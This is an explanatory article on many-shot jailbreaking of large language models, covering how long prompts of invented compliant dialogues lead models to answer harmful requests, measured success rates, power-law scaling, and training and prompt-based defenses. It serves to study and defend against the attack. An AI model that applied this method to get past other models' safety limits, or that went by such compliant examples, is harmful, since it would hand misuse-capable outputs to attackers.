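# Training-based and prompt-modification defenses against many-shot jailbreaking

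## How many-shot jailbreaking works and where it can be stopped

Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack on large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. A "jailbreak" is any technique that gets a model past the limits its developer trained into it. In this attack, the attacker fills a long prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and ends it with the real request. The model tends to continue the pattern and answer a question it would otherwise refuse. Each invented question-and-answer pair is a "shot". Researchers had already studied versions with a handful of shots, and Anil, Durmus and colleagues increased the number to hundreds in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a paper for the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Developers can respond by training the model to resist the pattern, or by acting on the prompt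 before the model answers it.

### What the attack exploits

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces an answer one token at a time, estimating what is likely to come next given everything before it. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory". The window has to hold the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any attached documents and the answer itself.

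At the start of 2023, a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's research summary *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). A little over a year later, some models could take 1,000,000. That size is now ordinary. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and most of its other recent models. It equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

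A conversation in the context window is one continuous string of text. The chat software inserts role tags to mark which parts come from the system (the developer's or operator's instructions), the user and the assistant (the model itself). *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) explains that training teaches the model to treat these roles differently. System text is authoritative. User text can contain anything, including typos and harmful requests. Assistant text in the training data usually shows the model following instructions within its limits, and it is the text the model is trained to produce. This may be part of why invented assistant replies influence the model.

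The limits come from safety training, which developers do after a model has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model example conversations with good replies and adjust its weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output) to make such replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. After both stages, a model will normally refuse to explain how to build a bomb.

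In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a model given a list of English words, each followed by its French translation, will translate the next English word without being told to. People constantly use this ability to get a particular format or to teach the model a new task. Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same ability, but with examples that show compliance with harmful requests.

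### The attack as Anil and colleagues tested it

To obtain their shots, Anil and colleagues had a model without harmlessness training write compliant answers to harmful questions. They shuffled the question-answer pairs and formatted them as an ordinary dialogue between a user and the model under attack, although that model had written none of the replies. They then added the target question and sent the whole dialogue to the model as a single query.

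In this plain form, the attack needed access to an API (application programming interface), which lets software send text directly to a model. This was because the ChatGPT and Claude.ai websites did not let users insert an invented dialogue history. The obstacle was modest, since developers sell API access widely and attackers can also change the labels and layout of the dialogue.

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. On requests for harmful material the attack did nothing at 5 shots and worked consistently at 256. "Consistently" does not mean every time, as the success rates for four kinds of request make plain:

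| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A classifier built on Claude 2.0 labelled replies as harmful or harmless, and its labels matched human labels in about 98 percent of 2,000 test cases. The longest prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens long, and the rate of harmful replies had still not levelled off at that length.

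Other behavior took fewer shots to elicit. When the shots showed an assistant insulting people who had asked innocent questions, about 8 were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult the user more than half the time. The researchers also gave Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B personality tests, which are sets of yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy. Around 128 shots were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answers. A yes or no is easier to extract than a page of instructions, so this result is better evidence of how widespread the weakness was than of how much damage it could do. A separate test on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, is closer to real misuse. In that test, 128 shots succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31 percent of requests, compared with 2 percent for the best rival attack that also needed no access to the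 model's weights.

The attack's success rate varies considerably among models from 2024 and 2025. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of about 10 percent against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 32 shots, with no added defense. At 256 shots, the rates were 10.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 63.5 percent. These results are not exactly comparable with those for Claude 2.0 because the requests and the judge were different, but the plain attack was clearly much less effective against the stronger models, though it still sometimes worked.

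### Why model size and prompt length matter

Anil and colleagues ran the attack on models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that larger ones tended to need fewer shots. They attribute this to larger models being better at in-context learning. Both the attack and harmless in-context learning improve with added examples according to a power law, which supports the idea that one mechanism underlies both. If so, weakening that mechanism to stop the attack would also weaken the harmless learning that users want.

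Size does not have this effect on jailbreaks in general. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models on ordinary jailbreak prompts. The larger models tended to be safer, but with so few models the trend was not statistically significant.

The results in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) complicate the in-context learning account. The researchers filled the context windows of Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens of different kinds of text. Harmless question-and-answer pairs produced jailbreaks about as well as harmful ones, and often better on the Llama models. Even meaningless placeholder text worked on some models. They conclude that context length matters more than content, and that safety training becomes unreliable in long contexts generally.

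Their main experiments, however, opened each prompt with an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave. Under a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted, though they misbehaved more often near the maximum length. Content also mattered. Anil and colleagues could not extract deceptive material from Claude 2.0 with shots drawn only from the discrimination category, but they succeeded with a broad mix of other topics. Length and content probably both contribute. Length seems to weaken a model's refusals when something else in the prompt already encourages it to comply, and in the plain attack only the examples provide that encouragement. A filter that looks only for harmful examples could therefore miss some long-context attacks.

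Anthropic says the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely is to shorten the context window. If 200 to 250 shots take 70,000 tokens, each shot takes roughly 300, so a 4,000-token window would hold about a dozen shots and a million-token window over 3,000. With only a dozen shots, Claude 2.0 almost never complied with the harmful requests in the table. But a 4,000-token window is too short for a book, a long contract or a large body of code, which is why developers lengthened the window. It also would not have stopped the attack that elicited insults, which needed only 8 short examples.

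### Where a defender can act

Without shortening the context window, a developer can defend against many-shot jailbreaking by changing the model's weights or how the prompt is handled. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) makes this distinction for jailbreak defenses in general, and Chen and colleagues make it for many-shot attacks. It leaves out interventions on the output, where a filter can check an answer before the user sees it, and on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Ackerman and Panickssery tried steering the activations against many-shot attacks but gave up because the intervention was either too weak to matter or strong enough to also disrupt normal use of the context.

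A training-based defense includes many-shot jailbreaks in safety training. The developer fine-tunes the model on many-shot prompts followed by appropriate replies, or uses the prompts in reinforcement learning and gives harmful replies a low reward. The defense does not change the prompts that users send. Because the protection is in the weights, it remains when other people run an open-weight model on their own machines, although anyone who has the weights can remove it with further training.

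Prompt-based defenses don't change the model's weights, so even a company that only has API access can use them. They can add text to the prompt, remove or rewrite text in it, or classify it. To see how these differ, suppose a developer has trained a model to answer in plain prose, and a user wants it to rhyme, which stands in here for harmful behavior. The user sends one message containing 200 invented exchanges, labelled "User" and "Assistant", in which the assistant names the capital of some country in a rhyming couplet. The last line asks for the capital of Peru.

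| Defense | What the model receives |
| --- | --- |
| None | The 200 rhymed exchanges and the question about Peru |
| Training | The same text, but the model's weights are different |
| Adding a warning | A note that the message may try to draw the model into rhyme, then the exchanges and the question, then a short reminder |
| Adding examples | A few exchanges in which the assistant declines to rhyme, then the 200 rhymed ones and the question |
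| Removing text | The exchanges and the question without the "User" and "Assistant" labels |
| Rewriting text | A paraphrase of the whole message, written by a second model |
| Classifying | Nothing, or an altered message, if the classifier flags the prompt; otherwise the original |

Adding text to the prompt leaves the attacker's text unchanged, so it works only if the added text influences the model more. The warning in the table corresponds to what Anthropic calls the Cautionary Warning Defense, and the added refusals correspond to the In-Context Defense.

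Removal defenses try to delete whatever makes the pattern easy for the model to pick up. Ackerman and Panickssery strip role tags from the user's message on the hypothesis that the tags make the invented dialogue more salient to the model. *JailbreakZoo* (2024), a survey of attacks and defenses, traces rewriting defenses to earlier work that paraphrased prompts or split them into tokens in unusual ways, followed by SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a prompt with altered characters and compares the replies. These methods were designed for attacks that depend on exact wording. A many-shot prompt depends on it much less, and a faithful paraphrase of 200 rhymed exchanges might well still rhyme. Paraphrasing also requires a second model call, and in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* its effect on ordinary jailbreaks depended heavily on the model being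 protected.

An input classifier is a separate model or probe that judges whether a prompt is an attack. The developer must also decide how to handle flagged prompts, such as by blocking them or adding a warning, so classification is often paired with one of the other methods. Anthropic reported more success with classifying and modifying prompts than with fine-tuning. This pairing leaves most users' prompts unchanged, but the classifier must distinguish attacks from legitimate prompts with the same structure. For example, a translator might paste in 200 sample sentences to set a house style and then make a request, just as a many-shot attack puts a request after a long list of examples.

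## Delaying an attack versus preventing it: how defenses are measured

A defense can stop every attack in a test and still fail against a longer prompt. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker chooses the prompt's length, up to the limit of the context window, so researchers need to know how quickly the risk grows with the number of shots. They measure this using attack success rate and negative log-likelihood (NLL).

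### Two ways to score an attack

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Researchers run the attack on a set of requests and have a classifier or a person judge each reply. This works on any model that returns text, and it measures the outcome people worry about. Chen and colleagues, for example, report success rates for their defense, with the classifier LlamaGuard-3 as the main judge.

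The judge introduces some error. When Anil and colleagues used GPT-4 to label replies to HarmBench requests, it agreed with the benchmark's own labels 91 percent of the time. If a defense lowers the measured success rate by only a few points, its actual effect may therefore be smaller or larger than measured.

A success rate near zero is also hard to interpret. The attack's success rate against Claude 2.0 on violent or hateful requests was zero at 16 shots and 39 percent at 205, so anyone who tested only the shorter prompts would have thought the model was safe. Even at a single length, a small test can miss rare successes. If an attack works 1 percent of the time, a test of 256 requests will record no successes about one time in thirteen.

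To compute the NLL, researchers don't let the model write anything. They take a harmful answer that already exists, calculate the probability that the model would produce exactly that text, and take minus the logarithm. A probability of one half gives an NLL of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and one in a million gives 13.8, so a higher number means a safer model. In symbols, it is the average of

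−log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)

over many prompts, where the q's and a's are the questions and answers in the n shots, q\* is the real request and a\* is the harmful answer to it.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer can reveal a trend before any attack succeeds. If ten more shots raised the probability of that answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the NLL would fall from 13.8 to 9.2, while the success rate in a test of a few hundred requests would almost certainly stay at zero. The NLL also takes little compute to measure, since one pass over a 100-shot prompt gives values for all 100 answers, each preceded by a different number of shots.

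NLL is limited because it measures the probability of only one particular wording. Anil and colleagues add up the NLLs of all the tokens in an answer, and for Claude 2.0 the totals on seriously harmful requests were in the hundreds. An NLL of 400 is a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷⁴, yet at 64 shots the model complied with between 14 and 37 percent of such requests. A harmful answer can be worded in many ways, and the attacker will usually accept any of them. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore call the NLL of a particular bad reply a "proxy" for the chance of a jailbreak. The problem mostly disappears on yes-or-no questions, because there is only one harmful answer.

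For longer answers, researchers also need success rates to find the NLL at which attacks begin to work. A threshold from one paper doesn't apply to another. Ackerman and Panickssery average the NLL over the tokens of an answer, so their values are near 1, while Anil and colleagues' are in the hundreds.

NLL also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Anil and colleagues left Google DeepMind's models out of their comparison for this reason. Outside researchers testing a commercial model can often measure only success rates.

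### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the NLL of a harmful answer falls with the number of shots, n, according to a power law:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve. If K is zero, C is the NLL after one shot. The exponent α sets how fast the NLL falls, because each doubling of the number of shots divides the first term by 2^α, which is about 1.4 when α is 0.5. K is the floor that the NLL approaches as n grows and the first term shrinks towards zero.

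When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with intercept log C and steepness α. A positive K makes the line level off. Over a short range of shots, though, a higher K and a lower α can look much the same, since both flatten the line.

A higher intercept here means a safer model. Anil and colleagues mistakenly write in a figure caption that safety training decreases the intercept, but their main text correctly describes an increase.

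### A worked example

In an invented model with K = 0, C = 40 and α = 0.5, the NLL after n shots is 40/√n. If attacks succeed once the NLL falls to 5, the attacker needs 64 shots, because 40/√64 = 5. In general, if the threshold is T, the attacker needs (C / (T − K))^(1/α) shots, provided that K is below T.

The table shows what happens when a defender changes one parameter at a time. The prompt lengths again assume about 300 tokens per shot.

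| Change | Shots needed | Prompt length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64 | 19,000 |
| C doubled to 80 | 256 | 77,000 |
| K raised to 3 | 400 | 120,000 |
| α halved to 0.25 | 4,096 | 1.2 million |
| α reduced to 0 | No number is enough | – |
| K raised above 5 | No number is enough | – |

Doubling C makes the attack four times as long, which is only a minor inconvenience for an attacker who generates shots with a second model. Halving α makes it 64 times as long, too long for a million-token window. If α is zero, the NLL stays at 40 however many shots the attacker adds. If K is above 5, extra shots lower the NLL, but it levels off before the attack works.

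By this measure, a lasting defense lowers α or raises K, while a defense that only raises C delays the attack. Strictly speaking, lowering α also only delays the attack unless α reaches zero, and raising K only delays it if K stays below the threshold, but these delays can be far longer. Anil and colleagues set the same standard, and their own attempts at training failed it because they raised the intercept but left the slope about the same. In their summary for Anthropic, they wrote that fine-tuning had "merely delayed the jailbreak". Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the slope with a different mix of training data.

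### When a delay is enough

An attacker can't send a prompt longer than the context window, so if a defense pushes the required number of shots past that limit, the plain attack fails, as it would if α were zero. Anil and colleagues concede that raising the intercept "might suffice for bounded-context models deployed in production".

The delay can be very large when the slope is shallow. If K is zero, multiplying C by some factor multiplies the number of shots needed by that factor to the power 1/α. Doubling C multiplies the shots by 4 when α is 0.5, but by 1,024 when α is 0.1. With a shallow slope, a modest increase in C could therefore raise the number of shots needed beyond what any attacker could fit into a prompt.

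Ackerman and Panickssery made such a projection for their fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On one set of harmful questions, they estimated that jailbreaks begin when the average NLL per token falls to about 1.0. They tested up to 48 shots and extrapolated that the model would reach that value at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. This is about four times the 8,192-token window they give for the model, so within that window the delay would amount to prevention. However, Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, about four times the length needed for 256 such shots.

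A delay that is sufficient today can therefore become insufficient when a developer lengthens the context window, even if the defense and the attack stay the same. An attacker can also undo the delay without a longer prompt. Anil and colleagues found that combining many-shot jailbreaking with another technique can lower the intercept, and the exponential relationship then reduces the number of shots the attacker needs. In the worked example, a combined attack that halved C would need 16 shots against the undefended model. Against the model whose C the defender had doubled, it would need 64, the same number the original attack needed before the defense. This is the main reason to prefer defenses that change α or K, even for a model with a short window.

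### How far to trust the curve

All of these projections assume that the curve keeps its shape for prompts longer than those researchers tested. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compares the power law with three other formulas on seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The tasks included reasoning questions, personality tests and many-shot jailbreaks. The formulas fitted about equally well, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. The power law describes the data well, but the other formulas can give different forecasts for longer prompts.

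One of the alternatives is a Bayesian formula, in which the task "answer harmful requests" starts with a low prior probability and each shot raises that probability. In an experiment with small models trained on artificial data, Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to the first 5 percent of the points and predicted the rest. The Bayesian formula had the smallest error, 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the power law. They also used it to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning had lowered the prior probability of harmful behavior, but enough shots still overcame it. So the conclusion that training delays the attack rather than preventing it doesn't depend on the power law being the right formula.

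Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, took a similar approach but looked at probabilities rather than their logarithms. They gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters yes-or-no personality questions, with up to 128 shots of undesirable answers. The probability of an undesirable answer followed an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then suddenly, then levelling off. In their formula, the logarithm of the odds starts at a negative number and rises with a power of the number of shots. As an invented example, suppose the log-odds are −8 + √n, where n is the number of shots. The probability of an undesirable answer is then 98 percent at 144 shots and 50 percent at 64, but under 2 percent at 16, so a tester who stopped there would see almost nothing wrong.

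The formula predicted the crossover point, where the undesirable answer becomes the likelier one, with a correlation of 0.97. If that held for real misuse, developers could estimate how close a model is to failing. But unlike a yes-or-no question, a request for a page of instructions has no single harmful answer and no clear crossover point.

Kim and colleagues' results fit a smooth curve less well. With an instruction to misbehave at the top of the prompt, success rates peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, declined, and rose again near the maximum length. A test only at lengths between these would have missed both weak points. They also filled the same 128,000-token window with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples, and found that success depended more on the number of tokens than on the number of shots, so the n in the power law may partly reflect length. This doesn't refute the power law for the plain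 attack, which doesn't include an instruction to misbehave, but it is a good reason to test a defense at many lengths, including the longest the model accepts.

### Harmless learning and the toy model

Anil and colleagues also measured in-context learning on six question-answering datasets unrelated to safety, which cover logic, trivia and common sense. They used Claude 2.0's base model and computed the NLL of the answers the examples were meant to teach. The NLL fell along similar power laws. They take this as evidence that the attack and harmless learning share a mechanism, but it is suggestive at best, because different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape.

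To see where a power law might come from, they analyzed a simplified mathematical model of in-context learning. It concerns an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The process has three stages:

1. The early layers of the network gather the information in each shot onto the shot's last token.
2. A single attention head gives equal weight to all of these last tokens and passes on the average.
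3. The later layers use the average, together with the final question, to produce an answer.

Each of the 200 rhymed exchanges about capital cities gives a noisy indication that answers should rhyme, and the average of many indications is more reliable than any one of them. With n randomly chosen shots, the typical error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Errors in opposite directions cancel to a first approximation, so the gap between the expected probability of a successful attack and its limit is proportional to the square of the error, or 1/n. If the limit isn't zero, the NLL follows the power law with α = 1, and K is minus the logarithm of the limiting probability.

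The marker at the start of every prompt can produce the same exponent. The attention head also attends to this marker, and the marker's share of attention shrinks roughly as 1/n as the number of shots, n, grows.

In this toy model, a defender can lower α only by changing how the head averages. The defender can instead raise K by changing what the later layers do with the average, even when that average is perfect.

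Real models are more complicated because they have many attention heads, which need not weight every shot equally, and because information can reach the answer by other routes. The toy model also gives an exponent of 1 for networks of any size, whereas Anil and colleagues measured larger exponents in larger models. They left testing for either mechanism in a real model to future work. Chen and colleagues have since proposed that the shots instead act as a kind of implicit fine-tuning.

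## Fine-tuning models to refuse many-shot attacks

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, so an obvious response to many-shot jailbreaking is to do more of that training or to include the attacks in it. Anil and colleagues tried both at Anthropic and tracked the intercept and slope during training. In every experiment, the intercept rose and the slope stayed about the same. A few months later, Meta reported a much better result for its Llama 3 models, but outside tests of the smallest model don't support this.

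### More of the ordinary training

Anil and colleagues first tested whether developers could solve many-shot jailbreaking by using more data and computing power in ordinary safety training. They measured the NLL of harmful answers after different numbers of shots, at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The training data consisted of general conversations, with no many-shot attacks added. The harmful answers were insults and, for reinforcement learning, also deceptive material.

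Training made a harmful answer less likely when the prompt contained no shots, but each added shot still raised its probability about as fast as before. On logarithmic axes, the lines moved up but their slope stayed roughly the same. The researchers also saw no significant change in K, the floor of the curve and the only other parameter that could give lasting protection.

Part of the rise in the intercept could have come from a change in the model's effective temperature, which is how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning can make a model concentrate its probability on a few wordings, which lowers the probability it gives to almost any text written by someone else, harmful or not. To check this, Anil and colleagues recomputed the NLL of insults for Claude 2.0 at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. The best temperature lowered the intercept only slightly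 compared with how much it had risen during reinforcement learning, so temperature was probably not the main cause.

### Supervised training on the attack itself

Next, they fine-tuned a model on many-shot prompts, each followed by a harmless reply. They wanted the model to resist the attack without losing its ability to work with long prompts, so they also included prompts that weren't attacks. The questions and answers in the shots could each be harmful or harmless, and so could the final question, which gave eight combinations. Some prompts showed an assistant answering harmful questions, some showed it refusing them, and others were ordinary conversation.

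The training prompts contained 1 to 10 shots. The researchers then tested the model on 1 to 30 shots, to see whether the training also worked on longer prompts, and repeated the measurements as training progressed to about a billion tokens. They used four kinds of test:

| Shots in the prompt | Final question | Answer whose NLL they measured | Slope after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful questions, harmful answers | Harmful | Harmful | Largely unchanged |
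| Harmless questions, harmful answers | Harmless | Harmful | Largely unchanged |
| Harmful questions, harmless answers | Harmful | Harmless | Close to zero |
| Harmless questions, harmless answers | Harmless | Harmless | Close to zero |

The top row shows the standard attack. Training raised its intercept, as ordinary safety training had, but the model still picked up harmful behavior from the examples. This is disappointing because the model was trained on many such prompts, each ending in a harmless reply.

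### Reinforcement learning with attack prompts

In reinforcement learning, a model that gives a harmful reply to an attack during training receives a low reward for it. This could plausibly work better than supervised training because it directly penalizes the model's own failures.

Anil and colleagues started from their usual mix of reinforcement learning prompts, with one portion for teaching helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They replaced the harmlessness portion with many-shot prompts of up to 10 shots. A preference model, trained to score replies as human raters would, supplied the rewards. They trained a smaller version of Claude 2.0 that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They called this model Claude Instant in the April 2024 version of the paper.

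The results were much the same as with supervised training. The intercept for harmful answers rose, and the slope didn't fall. The share of attack prompts in the mix made no qualitative difference, even when they made up half of it.

The researchers concluded that none of these methods gave lasting protection. They did not rule out that a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning would work, but they expected one without side effects to be hard to find.

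### Why harmless examples stopped having an effect

In the bottom two rows of the table, examples of harmless answers made further harmless answers more likely before the targeted training, as expected from in-context learning. Oddly, after enough supervised training, the examples no longer had this effect.

Anil and colleagues' explanation is that the examples gave the model no new information, because it had already learned what harmless answers look like. Similarly, a model that always answers in plain prose gains little from 200 examples of such answers.

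Training may instead have impaired the model's ability to learn from prompts, which would be more worrying. A flat line is consistent with either explanation, since the examples have no effect in both cases.

The top two rows are good evidence that the model hadn't lost its general ability to learn from its prompt, since it still learned harmful behavior from examples. The height of the flat line also helps show whether the model had merely stopped using the examples or had learned the harmless answers during training. If it had stopped using the examples, harmless answers would have stayed as unlikely as they used to be without any, whereas if it had learned the answers, they would be likely from the start. In the supervised experiment, the intercept for harmless answers didn't rise, which is consistent with the model having learned them.

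The intercept for harmless answers did rise during reinforcement learning, so the same check is less reassuring there. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model had developed its own style of harmless answer, different from that of the test answers. This is plausible because reinforcement learning rewards good replies without requiring particular wording.

A narrower impairment is harder to rule out. In the supervised data, the right final answer was harmless whatever the shots showed, so a model could do well by learning to disregard some of what examples demonstrate. This might also affect a user who gives examples to set an unusual format or tone. Anil and colleagues measured learning on harmless tasks only in Claude 2.0's base model, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning has this effect. Ackerman and Panickssery found that their fine-tuned model learned a number task from examples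 as well as before, but they had included similar tasks in its training to protect that ability.

### The argument that training only delays the attack

From these experiments, Anil and colleagues drew a general argument against relying on this kind of training. It has three premises:

1. Training raises the intercept but leaves the slope in place, so every added shot continues to make a harmful answer more likely.
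2. Attackers can write longer prompts as developers lengthen context windows.
3. Attackers can lower the intercept again by combining many-shot jailbreaking with another technique.

If the slope persists, prompts can grow without limit, and K is low enough for the attack to work at all, a long enough prompt will succeed. An attacker who combines many-shot jailbreaking with other techniques may not have to wait for a longer context window.

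An attacker can break the invented model from the worked example with 64 shots. Multiplying C by ten would raise this to 6,400 shots, or about 1.9 million tokens, which is too long for a million-token window. But if another technique then halved C, the attacker would need only 1,600 shots, or about 480,000 tokens, which would fit.

The claim about the slope is the weakest of the three because it depends on the training Anil and colleagues tried. Their targeted training used only attacks of 10 shots or fewer, and training on longer attacks might have had a different effect. They also tested the supervised model only up to 30 shots, so the claim that the slope persists in prompts with thousands of shots is an extrapolation.

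The short length of the training attacks is probably not the whole explanation, however. If the model had learned to resist attacks of up to 10 shots but failed to generalize to longer ones, the curve should have been flat up to 10 shots and then started to fall. Anil and colleagues describe no such bend. Ackerman and Panickssery, who did flatten the slope, attribute this to including attacks with altered role tags in the training data.

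Prompts have already grown longer, regardless of how models were trained. The evidence on combined attacks doesn't depend on the training attacks being short either, but it is incomplete because Anil and colleagues tested the combinations on Claude 2.0, not on the models they had fine-tuned against many-shot attacks. One technique made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length, while another made them much more likely with no shots but had much less effect in longer prompts. Some combination would probably also work against a fine-tuned model, but the experiments don't show how much of the protection from fine-tuning it would remove.

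A theoretical argument supports the same conclusion. Anil and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Wolf and colleagues, who assumed that a language model uses its prompt as evidence for Bayesian updating. Under that assumption, a long enough prompt can elicit any behavior the model is capable of. Training that makes harmful answers rare, but leaves the model able to produce them, would then never be enough to defend against prompts of unlimited length. However, real models only approximate Bayesian updating, and their context windows are limited.

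### Meta's contrary report

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its open-weight models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, describes an attempt to defend them against many-shot attacks. Meta added examples of safe replies to prompts containing unsafe demonstrations to its supervised fine-tuning data. Anil and colleagues had done broadly the same, but Meta reported that the method greatly reduced harmful answers, "effectively neutralizing the impact of longer context attacks even for 256-shot attacks". It also reported little or no effect on over-refusal and on most measures of helpfulness.

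Meta tested safety in long contexts in two ways. In the many-shot test, the prompt was an invented chat history of unsafe requests and compliant replies, followed by a final request unrelated to the earlier ones. In the other test, called DocQA (document question answering), the model received a long document containing information that someone could misuse, along with questions about it. Meta measured the violation rate, the share of replies that break its safety policy. It also measured over-refusal, using harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend.

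Meta's published comparison is between the 405-billion-parameter model, with and without a separate safety classifier called Llama Guard, and two competing systems that Meta didn't name. Meta reported that its model had fewer violations and refused fewer harmless requests than one competitor. It reported that the model was significantly safer than the other but refused more harmless requests. The only number in the passage on long-context safety is the 256 shots. The violation rates appear in a chart, and Meta notes that outsiders can't reproduce them because the tests are internal.

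Meta also had no harmless prompts for the many-shot test, so it didn't measure over-refusal there. Its claim about over-refusal is based only on other kinds of prompts. A model could do well on all of them and still refuse a harmless prompt that is built like an attack, such as the translator's 200 sample sentences.

In an independent test, *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) found that plain many-shot attacks with 64 shots still succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B on 45 percent of the requests in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions. A request counted as a success if any of three tries worked.

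### What could explain the difference

Counting the best of three tries makes the attack look stronger than counting a single try. If every request had the same chance of success and the tries were independent, a 45 percent success rate over three tries would mean about 18 percent per try. The average rate per try could be as low as 15 percent, if each successful request worked only once, or as high as 45 percent, if each worked every time. Even at 15 percent, the attack would be far from neutralized. With no examples in the prompt, the same procedure gave a success rate of 0.6 percent, so the examples were responsible for the rest.

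The choice of judge doesn't explain the result either. Ma and colleagues used Meta's own classifier, Llama Guard 3, and also checked replies against a list of common refusal phrases. For this model and test, the two methods gave 45 and 49 percent. Ackerman and Panickssery found a similar weakness with a single answer per request. Before they fine-tuned it, Llama-3.1-8B gave inappropriate answers to 21 to 46 percent of harmful questions, depending on the question set and the judge. Their attacks had at most 48 shots and used the model's real role tags, so they probably looked much like Meta's invented chat histories.

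Model size may matter more. Meta published results for a model about 50 times as large as the one that outsiders tested. It also found that 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than 70-billion-parameter models to become comparably safe, and that larger models were better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar. The same training could therefore have worked well on the largest model but poorly on the smallest. But attacks on the larger Claude 2.0 models tended to need fewer shots, so size alone doesn't make a model safer against many-shot jailbreaking.

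The test prompts may also have made Meta's task easier. The final request in its test was unrelated to the shots. Anil and colleagues found that the attack was weaker for most kinds of request when none of the shots covered the same topic, although it still grew stronger with more shots. Ma and colleagues drew their shots from 12 topics, which would make it less likely that none of them matched the request's topic. Meta may also have generated its training and test prompts in similar ways, in which case the model would have been trained on prompts close to those in the test.

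Differences in setup can change the measured success rate substantially. Chen and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both attacked Llama-3.1-8B with 32 shots on AdvBench, using Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Chen and colleagues reported a success rate of 74.8 percent, while Ma and colleagues reported 31.9 percent, even with three tries. The gap of more than 40 points must come from other choices, such as which shots the researchers wrote and how they formatted them. A low violation rate on one company's internal prompts is therefore weak evidence about how the model would do on someone else's.

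Kim and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned model resisted prompts with 512 harmful examples better than the untuned one, but was more vulnerable to prompts with 512 harmless examples. Instruction tuning includes much more than Meta's defense against many-shot attacks, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of that defense. But we would expect this result if training had taught the model to be wary of harmful examples without making it safer in long contexts generally.

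Meta's training probably helped, and it may have worked very well on the 405-billion-parameter model, but the outside results show that it didn't neutralize the attack on the 8-billion-parameter model. Meta didn't publish a slope, and a high enough intercept could also produce a low violation rate at 256 shots, so its report doesn't directly contradict Anil and colleagues.

### Training on short attacks to stop long ones

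If the solution is to train on longer attacks, training will require a lot of compute, because a developer would have to process prompts with thousands of shots many times. It would require much less if training on short attacks also protected against long ones.

Training on short attacks can protect a model against longer ones of a different kind, called adversarial suffixes. These are strings of tokens added to the end of a harmful request, which a search procedure chooses to make the model comply. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to refuse requests with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of up to 120. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of attacks of every tested length by at least 30 percent. It took 12 to 14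 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

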